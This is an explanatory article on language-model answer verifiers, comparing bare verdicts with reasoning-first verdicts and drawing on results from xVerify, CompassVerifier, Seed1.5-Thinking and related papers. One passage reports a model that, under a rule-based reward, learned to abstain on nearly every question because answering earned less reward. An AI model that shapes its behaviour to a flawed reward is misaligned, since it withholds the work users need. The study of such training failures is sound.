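# Does an answer verifier need to reason before judging whether a response matches the reference answer?

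## What an answer verifier does, and what changes when it reasons first

An answer verifier, also called a grader or judge, is a language model that decides whether a response to a question is correct. It reads the question, the response and a reference answer, which the question's author considers correct, and returns a verdict. Some verifiers return the verdict immediately, often as a single word or letter. Others write out their reasoning first, which takes more time and computing power. It is not obvious that a model needs to reason to judge whether two answers agree.

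Verifiers score benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, and help train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions whose answers are already known, and a verifier checks each response. The verdict becomes the reward, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The number of verdicts grows quickly. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 160,000 of them, four for each of 40,000 questions, to train one small verifier. OpenAI has offered developers ready-made graders for both jobs, though it is now retiring them. These graders compare a response with a reference and return a number from 0 to 1.

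### Finding the answer, then comparing it

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for testing verifiers, treat the verifier as a function *F*. Its inputs are a question *q*, a response *r* and a reference answer *a*, and its output is 1 if the response agrees with the reference and 0 if not. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, a paper that introduces a family of trained verifiers, write the same function as two steps, one inside the other:

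*F*(*q*, *r*, *a*) = *ψ*(*ε*(*q*, *r*), *a*)

The inner function *ε* finds the final answer in the response. The outer function *ψ* compares that answer with the reference.

Suppose the question is how many subsets a set of 19 elements has, and the reference answer is 524288. A response might compute 2^18 = 262144, correct a miscount of the elements, and finish with 2^19. The extraction step has to pick out 2^19 and ignore the rest, which can be hard when the response is long. The responses in VerifyBench average 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many contain revisions and abandoned results. Searching the text for the reference answer isn't enough, because VerifyBench's annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then stated a different final answer. Developers often make extraction easier by telling the answering model to put its final answer in a LaTeX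 box, which a simple program can find, and passing only the box's contents to the verifier.

The verifier still has to compare 2^19 with 524288. Similarly, a chemistry response might say "sodium chloride" where the reference has NaCl, and a physics response might give 90 km/h where the reference has 25 m/s. The answers in all three pairs are semantically equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer to the question in different wording or notation. Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. If it asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife, "Michelle" is as good as "Michelle Obama", and if it asks for a height in metres, a number without a unit is enough. Chen and colleagues' *ψ* does not take the question as an input, which keeps the formula simple, but a verifier given only the two answers would have to guess in such cases.

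### What rules can settle

The cheapest way to compare two answers is to test whether they are the same string of characters. That test rejects all three pairs.

Symbolic checkers do better on the mathematical one. They parse both answers as expressions and use algebra to test whether they are equal. STACK, an online assessment system for mathematics, subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the pair if the difference simplifies to zero. Since 2^19 − 524288 is zero, the pair passes. The result depends on which test the developer picks. STACK also has a stricter test that compares the form of two expressions, and its documentation gives 2^2 and 4 as a pair that this test rejects. A rejection is also weaker evidence than an acceptance. *Function symbolicEqual*, the math.js manual page for a similar tool, explains that no program can always find the simplest form of a complicated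 expression, so the difference between two equal expressions may not simplify to zero.

Math-Verify, a checker for language models' answers to mathematics questions, is also rule-based. Chen and colleagues describe it as extracting the final answer with regular expressions (text patterns) and comparing it with the reference. They report that such tools handle LaTeX expressions and simple string patterns, but struggle to match "one hundred" with 100 and often extract the wrong number from a long response. Programmers can patch individual gaps. For example, ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker in a training framework, loads a library that converts number words into digits. But algebra can't match "sodium chloride" with NaCl, and only a program that can convert units can recognize that 90 km/h equals 25 m/s. *TinyV* (2025), a paper about right answers that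 verifiers reject, catalogues many more variants, including 3.14 and 3,14, which differ only in the regional convention for the decimal point.

How much this matters depends on the questions. Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that rules can check, compared with 45.4% of problems across a wider range of subjects. Relying on rules can severely harm training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer factual questions or admit ignorance, and scored it by its share of correct answers minus its share of false ones. The model scored 37.2 when trained with a language model as verifier, but −3.6 with a rule-based verifier. In the rule-based case, 3.6% of its responses were false, which implies that almost none were correct. It had learned to abstain on nearly every question, presumably because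 the rules so rarely recognised a correct answer that answering earned less reward than abstaining.

### Four ways of giving a verdict

So there is a good case for using a language model as the verifier. The developer then has to decide what the model should write, and four formats are common.

- A **bare verdict** is the judgment alone, usually one token such as "Yes" or "A".
- In **reasoning then verdict**, the verifier writes some sentences about the two answers and then its judgment.
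- In **verdict then explanation**, the judgment comes out first and the reasons follow.
- A **built-in thinking mode** belongs to the model and not to the prompt. Developers have trained such models to produce a long stretch of reasoning before any reply, so the verifier reasons even if the prompt says nothing about reasoning.

The order matters because of how language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on whatever the model has already written. Let *x* stand for the whole prompt, *v* for the verdict, *z* for reasoning that comes before it and *e* for an explanation that comes after. The model then draws its output from these probabilities:

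- bare verdict: *v* from *p*(*v* | *x*)
- reasoning then verdict: *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*), then *v* from *p*(*v* | *x*, *z*)
- verdict then explanation: *v* from *p*(*v* | *x*), then *e* from *p*(*e* | *x*, *v*)

With reasoning first, the verifier can write that 2^10 is 1024 and 2^9 is 512, then multiply them to get 524288 before it judges. With a bare verdict, the network must do all of this internally, in the computation that leads up to a single token. An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, because the verdict is already fixed and *e* does not appear in the probability of *v*. If the second sentence of the explanation shows that the two numbers are equal after all, the program that reads the verdict field will still record a "No". The request for an explanation might affect the verdict slightly, because it is part of *x*. A late explanation can still help a person who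 audits the verdicts, though the model has already committed to an answer when it writes the explanation.

A thinking mode works like reasoning first, except that the reasoning is usually much longer and harder to control through the prompt. In one setting, Li and colleagues limited verifiers to eight tokens of output. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models gave their verdicts within the limit. The Qwen3 models and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all of which think before they reply, produced no valid verdicts, most likely because the limit cut off their reasoning.

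### Grader prompts in use

Published prompts show that both main formats are in wide use, sometimes for very similar tasks.

The best-known bare-verdict prompt is the grader for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints it in full. After a page of examples and rules, the verifier must return the letter A, B or C, for correct, incorrect or not attempted, "with no text around it". The prompt also tells the verifier not to apologise or correct itself. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of how well models search the web for recent news, reuses this grader. *UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark for systems that select and compress documents, has a shorter prompt that permits only Yes or No.

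For mathematics, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o two expressions but not the question, and instructs it to reply "Yes" or "No" without a rationale. The prompt appears to be the equality check from OpenAI's *simple evals*, a small library of evaluation code that includes the MATH benchmark. *Nemotron-Math* (2025) sets almost the same task but has the verifier explain its reasoning "in a couple of sentences" before answering Yes or No.

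Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, also has its verifier reason first. Several later benchmarks have adapted its judge prompt. In the version that *MedBrowseComp* (2025) uses for medical questions, the verifier fills in three fields in order: the final answer it extracted, its reasoning, and "yes" or "no". It therefore writes out the two steps of the task separately before giving a verdict. *FrugalRAG* (2025) has a similar prompt that explicitly tells the verifier to judge whether the two answers are semantically equivalent. In the original benchmark, the verifier reasons twice, because *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, a reasoning model that thinks before it fills in any field.

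It is harder to tell whether TruthRL's verifier reasons before it judges. Its prompt requires a score of 1 or 0 and an explanation that is "as short as possible". The prompt mentions the explanation first, which suggests that the reasoning comes before the verdict, but in the paper's sample output the score comes first. The question in that sample was how often the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the reference answer was that she never has, and the response was 0. The verifier correctly accepted the response, but its explanation came after the score and so had no part in the decision. To ensure that the reasoning can affect the verdict, the output format has to put the reasoning first, as MedBrowseComp's does.

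These prompts also differ on what counts as a match. The GPT-4o equality prompt allows only trivial simplifications, and one of its worked examples gives "No" for 3245/5 against 649, with a note that the two are equal. By that standard, a verifier should probably also reject 2^19 against 524288. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a paper on checking scientific answers, uses a prompt that counts a fraction and its partial-fraction decomposition as equivalent, which takes much more algebra. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) rejects 6.28318 for 2π, while the Humanity's Last Exam judge makes allowance for estimates. SimpleQA's grader requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but its prompt lists 1.75 as a correct answer where the reference is 1.73 m. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page warns that a different judge model or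 prompt can change the result on edge cases such as acceptable precision. A verifier's accuracy therefore depends on the convention it is judged by, and comparing verdicts given with and without reasoning means little unless both follow the same convention.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's error is either a false positive, where it accepts a wrong response, or a false negative, where it rejects a correct one. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low when either one is low.

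The following made-up example has 100 responses, of which 45 are right and 55 wrong, the same proportions as in VerifyBench.

| Verifier | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 9 | 1 | 54 | 90% | 97% | 80% | 88% |
| Lenient | 44 | 1 | 9 | 46 | 90% | 83% | 98% | 90% |
| Accepts everything | 45 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 100% | 62% |

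The strict and lenient verifiers have the same accuracy, but they would affect a model's training differently. The strict one withholds the reward from a fifth of the right responses, while the lenient one rewards nine wrong responses.

The mix of responses matters too, as SimpleQA's grader shows. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its gradings, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions and used a ChatGPT grader to mark the answers. It rejected 56, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that 15 were right. Assuming, as the researchers did, that the grader made no mistakes among the answers it accepted, its accuracy was 98.5%, but more than a quarter of its rejections were wrong. The person got nearly everything right, so there were few real errors to reject, and the false negatives made up a large share of the rejections.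 For the same reason, an overall accuracy in the high nineties can hide a real difference between two verifiers.

### The question as Su and colleagues put it

Su and colleagues trained their verifier to give only a verdict, without written reasoning. Earlier work had found such reasoning useful, both with and without a reference answer. But for judging semantic equivalence, they wrote in their discussion, "it remains an open question how necessary in-depth rationales are".

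They attached two conditions: the response and the reference should be in the same language, and the comparison should focus on the conclusive part of the response. Their prompt meets the second condition by showing the verifier only the final step of the solution. This removes most of the extraction problem and leaves the comparison, *ψ*. It also excludes the case where there is no reference answer and the verifier has to work out what is correct. The question is therefore narrower than whether reasoning helps a model to judge, and it is a matter of degree, but it is still not trivial. For example, 2^19 and 524288 meet both conditions, but to accept them as a match, a verifier must either already know the value of 2^19 or work it out.

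## The case for a bare verdict

Developers who train verifiers to give only a verdict accept that reasoning helps language models with hard problems, but argue that comparing an answer with a reference is usually not hard. The reference already gives the correct answer, so the verifier only has to classify responses as matching or not matching, which a network can learn from labelled examples. A trained verifier then makes each judgment in a single token, and the probability of that token can serve as a graded score.

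### Comparing is easier than solving

Without a reference, a verifier has to check the solution itself, which Su and colleagues consider as difficult as finding the first mistake in it. Given an expert's answer, it can ignore the solution and compare conclusions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They had several graders mark one model's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, and measured agreement with the rule-based checker Math-Verify using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. Qwen3-1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the references and with its thinking mode switched off.

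Math-Verify supplied the correct marks, so this test covers only answers that rules can already settle. Chandak and colleagues therefore had people mark responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam-style questions whose answers are often in words. Qwen3-4B, again without thinking, agreed with a human marker almost as closely as a second human did. The researchers kept only questions specific enough to have a single right answer and discarded the rest, which was more than half.

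These results are good evidence that comparison is easy for small models, but weaker evidence for a bare verdict, because a model with its thinking mode off can still write a few sentences before it judges. For some tasks, the reference also makes judging harder. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking that a given graph has one is simple, but deciding whether that graph is the reference graph with its nodes relabelled can take far more work.

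### Putting the skill into the weights

According to Chen and colleagues, their comparison function *ψ* would have to repair syntax errors in mathematical answers, unify the notation, simplify the algebra and reconcile the units, then accept the pair if the two answers match. It would treat symbols similarly, with steps for character codes, fonts and the conventions of a field. For answers in words, it would score how well the two texts align and accept the pair if the score reaches a threshold.

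Chen and colleagues trained a model to learn these steps from examples instead of programming them. Most of the steps described are short, so it is plausible that a bare verdict could be enough. A network can probably recognise "alpha" as α while computing a single token. Algebraic simplification is the exception, since there is no limit to how many steps an expression might need.

The training method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with a verdict *v*, and training raises *p*(*v* | *x*). The verdicts can come from a teacher model that reasons first. Such a teacher writes some reasoning *z* and then a verdict, so its overall probability of giving the verdict *v* is a sum over all the reasoning that it might write:

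*p*(*v* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*v* | *x*, *z*)

A student trained on enough of the teacher's verdicts can learn to approximate the left-hand side directly, without writing any *z*. The developer then needs to generate reasoning only when the teacher labels the data, not each time the verifier runs. How well this works depends on whether the student can reach in one pass the verdicts that the teacher reached by writing out its reasoning.

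### A verdict token as a graded reward

Su and colleagues built their verifier without written reasoning at any stage. They took 20,000 questions from a collection of Chinese school mathematics problems and 20,000 from ExamQA, a set of college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects. ExamQA is multiple-choice, so they removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference. The school references often include explanation and average 34 to 54 words in the test data, depending on the school level, compared with 1.3 words in MATH.

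They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model (one with seven billion parameters) on these questions, and had a model about ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, mark its responses. They trained the verifier, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the marked responses. These varied in quality and formatting because the answering model improved as it trained, and Su and colleagues expected this variety to make the verifier more robust. The larger model's prompt allowed only YES or NO, so the verifier learned from verdicts without reasoning.

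The verifier's output can become a reward in two ways. The binary reward is 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. The soft reward uses the probability of the verdict token. Let *P*(1) be the probability that the verifier gives to "correct" and *P*(0) the probability that it gives to "incorrect", after reading the question, the reference and the last step of the response. The soft reward *R* is then:

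- *R* = *P*(1) if the verdict is "correct"
- *R* = 1 − *P*(0) if the verdict is "incorrect"
- *R* = 0 if the output is neither

If *P*(1) is 0.70 and *P*(0) is 0.28, with the remaining 0.02 spread over other tokens, the reward is 0.70 when the verifier outputs "correct" and 0.72 when it outputs "incorrect". The reward therefore hardly depends on which verdict the model samples. It is in effect the verifier's probability that the response is right, so a doubtful match gets an intermediate reward rather than 0 or 1.

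Written reasoning makes such a score harder to get. Once a verifier has written that two answers are equal, the probability of "correct" as its next word will usually be close to 1, even if it could easily have reasoned to the opposite conclusion. To recover a graded score, a developer would have to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the verdicts, whereas a bare verdict gives a score in one pass. That score may not be well calibrated, so responses scored 0.7 may not be right 70% of the time. Su and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the score is useful. In their training runs, the soft reward made little difference in mathematics and sometimes helped in other subjects.

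To justify their choice of teacher, Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the multi-subject questions. If half of the responses were right, a κ of 0.86 would mean the two models agreed on 93% of all responses. Taking a majority vote over several of the teacher's verdicts barely changed the agreement, so they used one verdict per response.

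These figures are about the 72B teacher, not the 7B verifier, and they compare one model with another, so mistakes that both models make would count as agreement. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test of the 7B verifier, using the paper's own benchmark, VerifierBench, which contains 2,817 responses on which other models had disagreed. The verifier judged 78.5% of them correctly, compared with 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. Training on bare verdicts clearly improved its judgment, though it still got more than a fifth of these difficult cases wrong.

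### Learning from a teacher that reasons

Chen and colleagues' xVerify models also output only a verdict, but they were trained on labels produced with reasoning. The researchers collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. The questions involve multiple choice, mathematics, short answers, or classification, where the task is to pick a label such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. The researchers selected 36,941 responses for training, and GPT-4o judged each one under two different prompts that both told it to reason step by step. People then judged the responses to the harder mathematics problems and every response on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed. Rewritten versions of existing examples brought the training set to 43,204.

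Chen and colleagues used this data to fine-tune 14 models from five families, ranging from 0.5B to 32B parameters. An xVerify model has to do more than Su and colleagues' verifier because it reads the whole response and must find the final answer as well as compare it with the reference answer.

People marked every response in both sets of test data. The test set has 6,122 responses from the same datasets as the training data. The generalization set has 6,468 responses from seven other datasets, and some of the answering models are also new. The smallest xVerify model scored 96.85% on the test set and 95.53% on the generalization set, while the 32B model scored 97.40% and 96.60%. Making the model 64 times larger improved accuracy on the generalization set by only about one point, which suggests that most of the comparisons in this data are easy for a model trained on similar ones.

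General-purpose judge models did much worse. Auto-J-13B, which writes a critique before its rating, reached 68.13% on the test set. It is an older model, and its developers trained it to rate responses out of ten, so its score is weak evidence about the value of reasoning. But writing a critique did not make up for the model's lack of relevant training.

### GPT-4o with and without reasoning

Chen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the question. They used GPT-4o as the verifier on both sets, with two prompts that share the same judging rules. With the first, GPT-4o gives only a verdict. With the second, it is told to think step by step and write out its reasoning before the verdict. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with each prompt.

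| Question type | Test set: responses | Bare | Reasoned | Generalization set: responses | Bare | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,663 | 96.75% | 97.23% | 1,796 | 95.38% | 94.88% |
| Mathematics | 2,331 | 95.80% | 95.88% | 1,948 | 94.76% | 94.71% |
| Short answer | 1,157 | 96.20% | 96.63% | 1,435 | 97.49% | 97.42% |
| Classification | 971 | 97.43% | 99.38% | 1,289 | 97.98% | 97.52% |
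| All | 6,122 | 96.39% | 96.95% | 6,468 | 96.18% | 95.92% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 0.56 points on the test set (about 34 more correct verdicts) and lowered it by 0.26 points on the generalization set (about 17 fewer). The net gain is 17 correct verdicts out of 12,590, at about one and a half times the cost. Chance could account for a good part of the difference on either set.

Reasoning barely helped with mathematics, which should benefit most if reasoning helps by letting the verifier calculate. It added about two correct verdicts in mathematics on the test set and lost one on the generalization set. More than half of the test-set gain, about 19 of the 34 verdicts, came from classification questions, which require no calculation. Perhaps reasoning made GPT-4o read the responses or the list of labels more carefully, but the advantage did not carry over to the classification questions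 in the generalization set.

Reasoning made GPT-4o more lenient in mathematics. It accepted more right responses but also more wrong ones, so its accuracy barely changed. On the generalization set, its F1 in mathematics rose from 87.91% to 88.34% even though its accuracy fell slightly. These scores imply that GPT-4o accepted 371 right responses without reasoning and 390 with it, while its total errors went from 102 to 103, so it must also have accepted about 20 more wrong responses. The same calculation for the test set gives roughly ten more right responses accepted and eight more wrong ones.

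Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting GPT-4o to reason does not reliably make it a better judge, and that fine-tuning may be the better option. Their fine-tuned 7B model, xVerify, supports this. It gave bare verdicts and scored 97.50% and 96.37% on the two sets, beating GPT-4o with either prompt on both. This comparison somewhat favours xVerify, because it learned from labels made under the same marking rules. The comparison between the two GPT-4o prompts doesn't have that problem. If anything, the labels should favour the reasoned verdicts, because GPT-4o's own step-by-step judgments were part of the labelling process.

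The test covers only GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was already right about 96% of the time without reasoning. That leaves little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. The test shows that reasoning adds little when a model of this ability judges ordinary benchmark answers. A sample with a larger share of responses that are hard to match to the reference could give a different result.

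### Training on both kinds of judgment

Liu and colleagues built the verifier CompassVerifier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 32B parameters on both direct judgments and reasoned ones, the latter written in response to three different prompts. More than half of the 96,832 training examples come from responses that weaker models had disagreed about, but on which DeepSeek-V3 reached the same verdict under several reasoning prompts. The rest are synthetic.

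Liu and colleagues used a direct prompt for the main evaluation, instructing the verifier not to work out the answer again, never to question the reference, and to return only A (correct), B (incorrect) or C (invalid). A response is invalid if it breaks off, repeats itself endlessly or refuses to answer. They count invalid responses as incorrect in the scores below, which are averages over four subject areas.

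| Verifier, answering directly | Accuracy on VerifierBench | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9% | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.8% | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1 |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 78.5% | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3 |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7 |

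Fine-tuning raised the 32B model's accuracy by 27 points while its output was still limited to a single letter. That gain is much larger than any effect of reasoning in the GPT-4o test, although the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity, because Liu and colleagues drew the training data and the benchmark from the same pool of responses.

These results support asking a trained verifier for a bare verdict, but they don't show that it can be trained without reasoning. CompassVerifier learned from written reasoning as well as verdicts, and its accuracy may depend on that reasoning. According to the project's web page, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *CompassVerifier* (2025), the verifier normally outputs a one-letter verdict but also has a reasoning mode for complex problems.

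### Unfamiliar and difficult equivalences

The main objection to all three systems is that a verifier trained this way may only recognise the kinds of equivalence in its training data. A reasoning verifier can break a new problem into familiar steps, but one that answers at once uses a fixed amount of computation for every pair and has to guess when a pair is unlike anything it was trained on.

Some of the published scores fit this worry. In mathematics, xVerify's 0.5B and 14B models have F1 scores of 93.74% and 95.73% on its own test set, but 80.00% and 90.20% on the generalization set. The smallest model therefore does much worse on unfamiliar mathematics, even though its overall accuracy hardly drops. On VerifierBench, xVerify-8B gets only 64.3% of the mathematics verdicts right, but GPT-4o does about as badly on the same questions (63.9%), so the low score may be due more to the benchmark's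 difficulty than to unfamiliarity.

The developers respond by adding artificial examples to the training data, to make more equivalences familiar to the verifier. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each mathematical reference answer in three to five equivalent forms, so that 2700 also appeared as 2.7 × 10^3 and as "two thousand seven hundred". They also renumbered the options of multiple-choice questions and used over 1,000 different phrasings for the sentence that states the final answer.

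Liu and colleagues did this more systematically. They converted each reference answer to a standard form and had DeepSeek-V3 write one to three alternatives, for instance by rationalising a denominator or turning a fraction into a decimal. A computer algebra program checked that every alternative was equivalent, and experts reviewed a sample. This gave 18,118 examples. Experts also went through 5,000 labelled responses and grouped the reasons for wrong verdicts into recurring patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then generated 24,294 examples of these patterns. In one pattern, the question asks for a simplified formula and the response gives an equivalent one that is not simplified, which the verifier should reject. In another, the response gives the right option letter with the wrong content, which the verifier should also reject.

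Without the equivalent formulas or the error patterns, CompassVerifier-7B scored 84.0% on VerifierBench. Adding the formulas alone raised this to 86.7%, the error patterns alone to 86.4%, and both together to 87.5%. But the researchers had found many of the error patterns while annotating VerifierBench, so these gains mostly show that the verifier can learn to avoid known mistakes.

A better test of unfamiliar material is the hard part of another benchmark, also called VerifyBench but unrelated to Li and colleagues' benchmark. CompassVerifier-7B scored 88.1% there, compared with 83.2% for xVerify-8B, 82.4% for Su and colleagues' verifier and 65.4% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training evidently carries over to new data to some extent. Prompt wording can be a bigger obstacle than new data. When Liu and colleagues switched to the benchmark's standard prompt, CompassVerifier-7B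 fell only to 86.0%, but neither xVerify nor Su and colleagues' verifier followed the instructions at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few public datasets to establish how well verifiers generalize.

Newer general models have also reduced the advantage of specialised training. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compares verifiers on four benchmarks, including VerifierBench. The specialised verifiers xVerify-8B and CompassVerifier-32B average 84.0% and 89.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, with no special training for the task, averages 91.0%. Its visible output is only "correct" or "incorrect", but a model of this kind can reason before it replies, so its score is not necessarily evidence for a bare verdict.

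Zhao and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that marking conventions often go unstated. If neither the question nor the prompt specifies whether 1 + 3.14 is acceptable for 1 + π, a verifier can't work it out by calculating more carefully. It has to know how markers usually treat such cases, which it can learn from examples. Zhao and colleagues had a system collect recurring errors, and turned the conventions behind them into short programs that run before GPT-5.4-Mini. Together with improved prompting, these programs raised the average to 93.1%. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements with the benchmarks' labels, and attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty labels and 27 to verifier errors.

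This partly supports the case for a bare verdict, because it means many apparent failures are not failures of reasoning. But a fine-tuned verifier stores its training data's conventions in its weights, where a developer can't inspect or edit them. If the next benchmark uses a different rounding rule, the verifier will still apply the old one with high confidence. Liu and colleagues avoided this issue in VerifierBench by leaving out numerical answers for which the acceptable precision was unclear.

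Augmentation also has a limit, which one of Liu and colleagues' error patterns illustrates. The reference is a very large number and the response is a power that doesn't equal it, so the verifier should reject the response. Training examples can teach the verifier that such a pair needs an exact match. But if the response is 7^23 and the reference is a twenty-digit number, the verifier still has to do the multiplication to tell whether they match.

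## The case for reasoning before the verdict

A verifier that writes before it judges can calculate 7^23 step by step. Repeated squaring gives 7^2 = 49, 7^4 = 2,401, 7^8 = 5,764,801 and 7^16 = 33,232,930,569,601. Because 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, multiplying 7^16, 7^4, 7^2 and 7 gives 27,368,747,340,080,916,343. Often the verifier can rule out a match without the full calculation, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. So 7^23 ends in 3 and can't match a reference answer that ends in any other digit.

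Developers of reasoning verifiers argue that many comparisons, like this one, require the verifier to derive the result because it can't recognise it. They also argue that verdicts given without reasoning on such pairs vary from one run to the next, and that a verifier handles unusual cases better after writing out what the question requires.

### Deriving a match

*SCI-Verifier* makes the first argument about science questions, whose answers often have several equivalent forms. Its grading prompt gives this pair as an example:

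(2*x* − 7) / ((*x* + 1)(*x* − 2)) and 3/(*x* + 1) − 1/(*x* − 2)

A verifier can show that they are equal by putting the second expression over a common denominator, which makes the numerator 3(*x* − 2) − (*x* + 1), or 2*x* − 7. It can also test a few values of *x*. Both expressions equal 3.5 at *x* = 0 and 2.5 at *x* = 1. These matches don't prove that the expressions are equal everywhere, though a single mismatch would prove that they differ.

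The researchers wrote two versions of this prompt, one requiring a step-by-step analysis and one allowing only the verdict. Both include instructions to check algebraic equivalence step by step and, if uncertain, to test the expressions at several points, even though a verifier that may output only a verdict has nowhere to write those steps.

The example shows that some pairs need working out, but not how common such pairs are. Feng, An and colleagues (2025) give a rough indication in *CoSineVerifier*, a paper about a verifier that can run code. They collected 1.14 million responses, mostly to science and mathematics questions, and had three models judge each response three times. The nine verdicts differed for about 63,000 responses, or 5.6%. Unanimous verdicts can be wrong, and some of the disagreements had nothing to do with calculation. Still, these models had no visible trouble with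 the great majority of comparisons.

Feng and colleagues then had a language model sort the disputed cases by type of error. The largest category was inaccurate calculation, at 25%, followed by sequences and other answers that don't exactly match the reference, at 20%. They conclude that calculation is the main weakness of existing verifiers. However, they define inaccurate calculation as a mathematically incorrect final value, which is a fault in the response rather than in the verifier's working. The figure is at most weak evidence for their conclusion, because a verifier might misjudge a response with a wrong number for another reason, such as picking out the wrong line.

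### Verdicts that change from run to run

ByteDance built one verifier of each kind while developing a reasoning model, and describes both in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The first, Seed-Verifier, reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It returns "YES" if the two answers are essentially equivalent according to a set of human-written principles, and "NO" otherwise. ByteDance found that it could be inconsistent about equivalent answers in different formats. For example, it might return "YES" for 2^19 and 524288 on one occasion and "NO" on another.

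This can happen because language models usually sample their output at random from the probabilities they compute. If the probability of "YES" for a given pair is *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 2% when *p* = 0.99 and 42% when *p* = 0.7.

A developer can stop the flipping without any reasoning by always taking the more probable verdict. With *p* = 0.7, the verifier would then accept 2^19 every time. With *p* = 0.4, it would reject the answer every time, which is consistent but wrong. Another option is Su and colleagues' soft reward, which turns the uncertainty into an intermediate score. But neither method helps the verifier determine whether the answers match. The main argument for reasoning is that it can remove the uncertainty that causes the flipping.

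Reasoned verdicts can flip too, because the verifier also samples its reasoning. They are stable only if almost all the reasoning the verifier might write leads to the same verdict. That is likely for 2^19, since every correct calculation ends at 524288. It is less likely when the doubt is about a marking convention, such as how many decimal places the answer needs, because the verifier can argue for either side.

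### Writing down what the question requires

ByteDance also reports that Seed-Verifier struggled with edge cases and that a verifier that reasons in detail handled them better. It doesn't say what these cases were, but the reasoning prompt in *SCI-Verifier* suggests how writing out the reasoning might help. The verifier first checks that the response is complete and doesn't refuse to answer or repeat itself. It then identifies the question's strict requirements, such as an exact match, a particular order or a full list of answers, before comparing the response with the reference.

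Suppose the reference is "27/7, −8/7" and the response gives the same two numbers in reverse. The response is right if the question asks for the roots of an equation, but wrong if it asks for the coordinates of a point. Similarly, the interval from 0 to 2 and the set {0, 1, 2} match only if the question is about whole numbers. A reasoning verifier can state such a condition before comparing the answers.

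Reasoning before the verdict helps only with requirements that the verifier can find in the question or the prompt, not with the unstated marking conventions that Zhao and colleagues describe. Writing at length about an edge case can also produce a justification for accepting a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-4o accepted more wrong mathematics responses with reasoning than without it in Chen and colleagues' test.

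### ByteDance's two verifiers compared

The second of ByteDance's verifiers, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, writes a detailed comparison of the response and the reference answer before its verdict. ByteDance treated verification as a verifiable task and trained the model on it alongside other mathematical reasoning tasks. A response either matches its reference or doesn't, so a program can check the verdict against a known label, just as it can check the solution to a mathematics problem. Nobody has to write model explanations, because the reward can depend on the verdict alone and the verifier can learn whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

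| Verifier | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 human-labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | above 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | above 99% | 99.3% |

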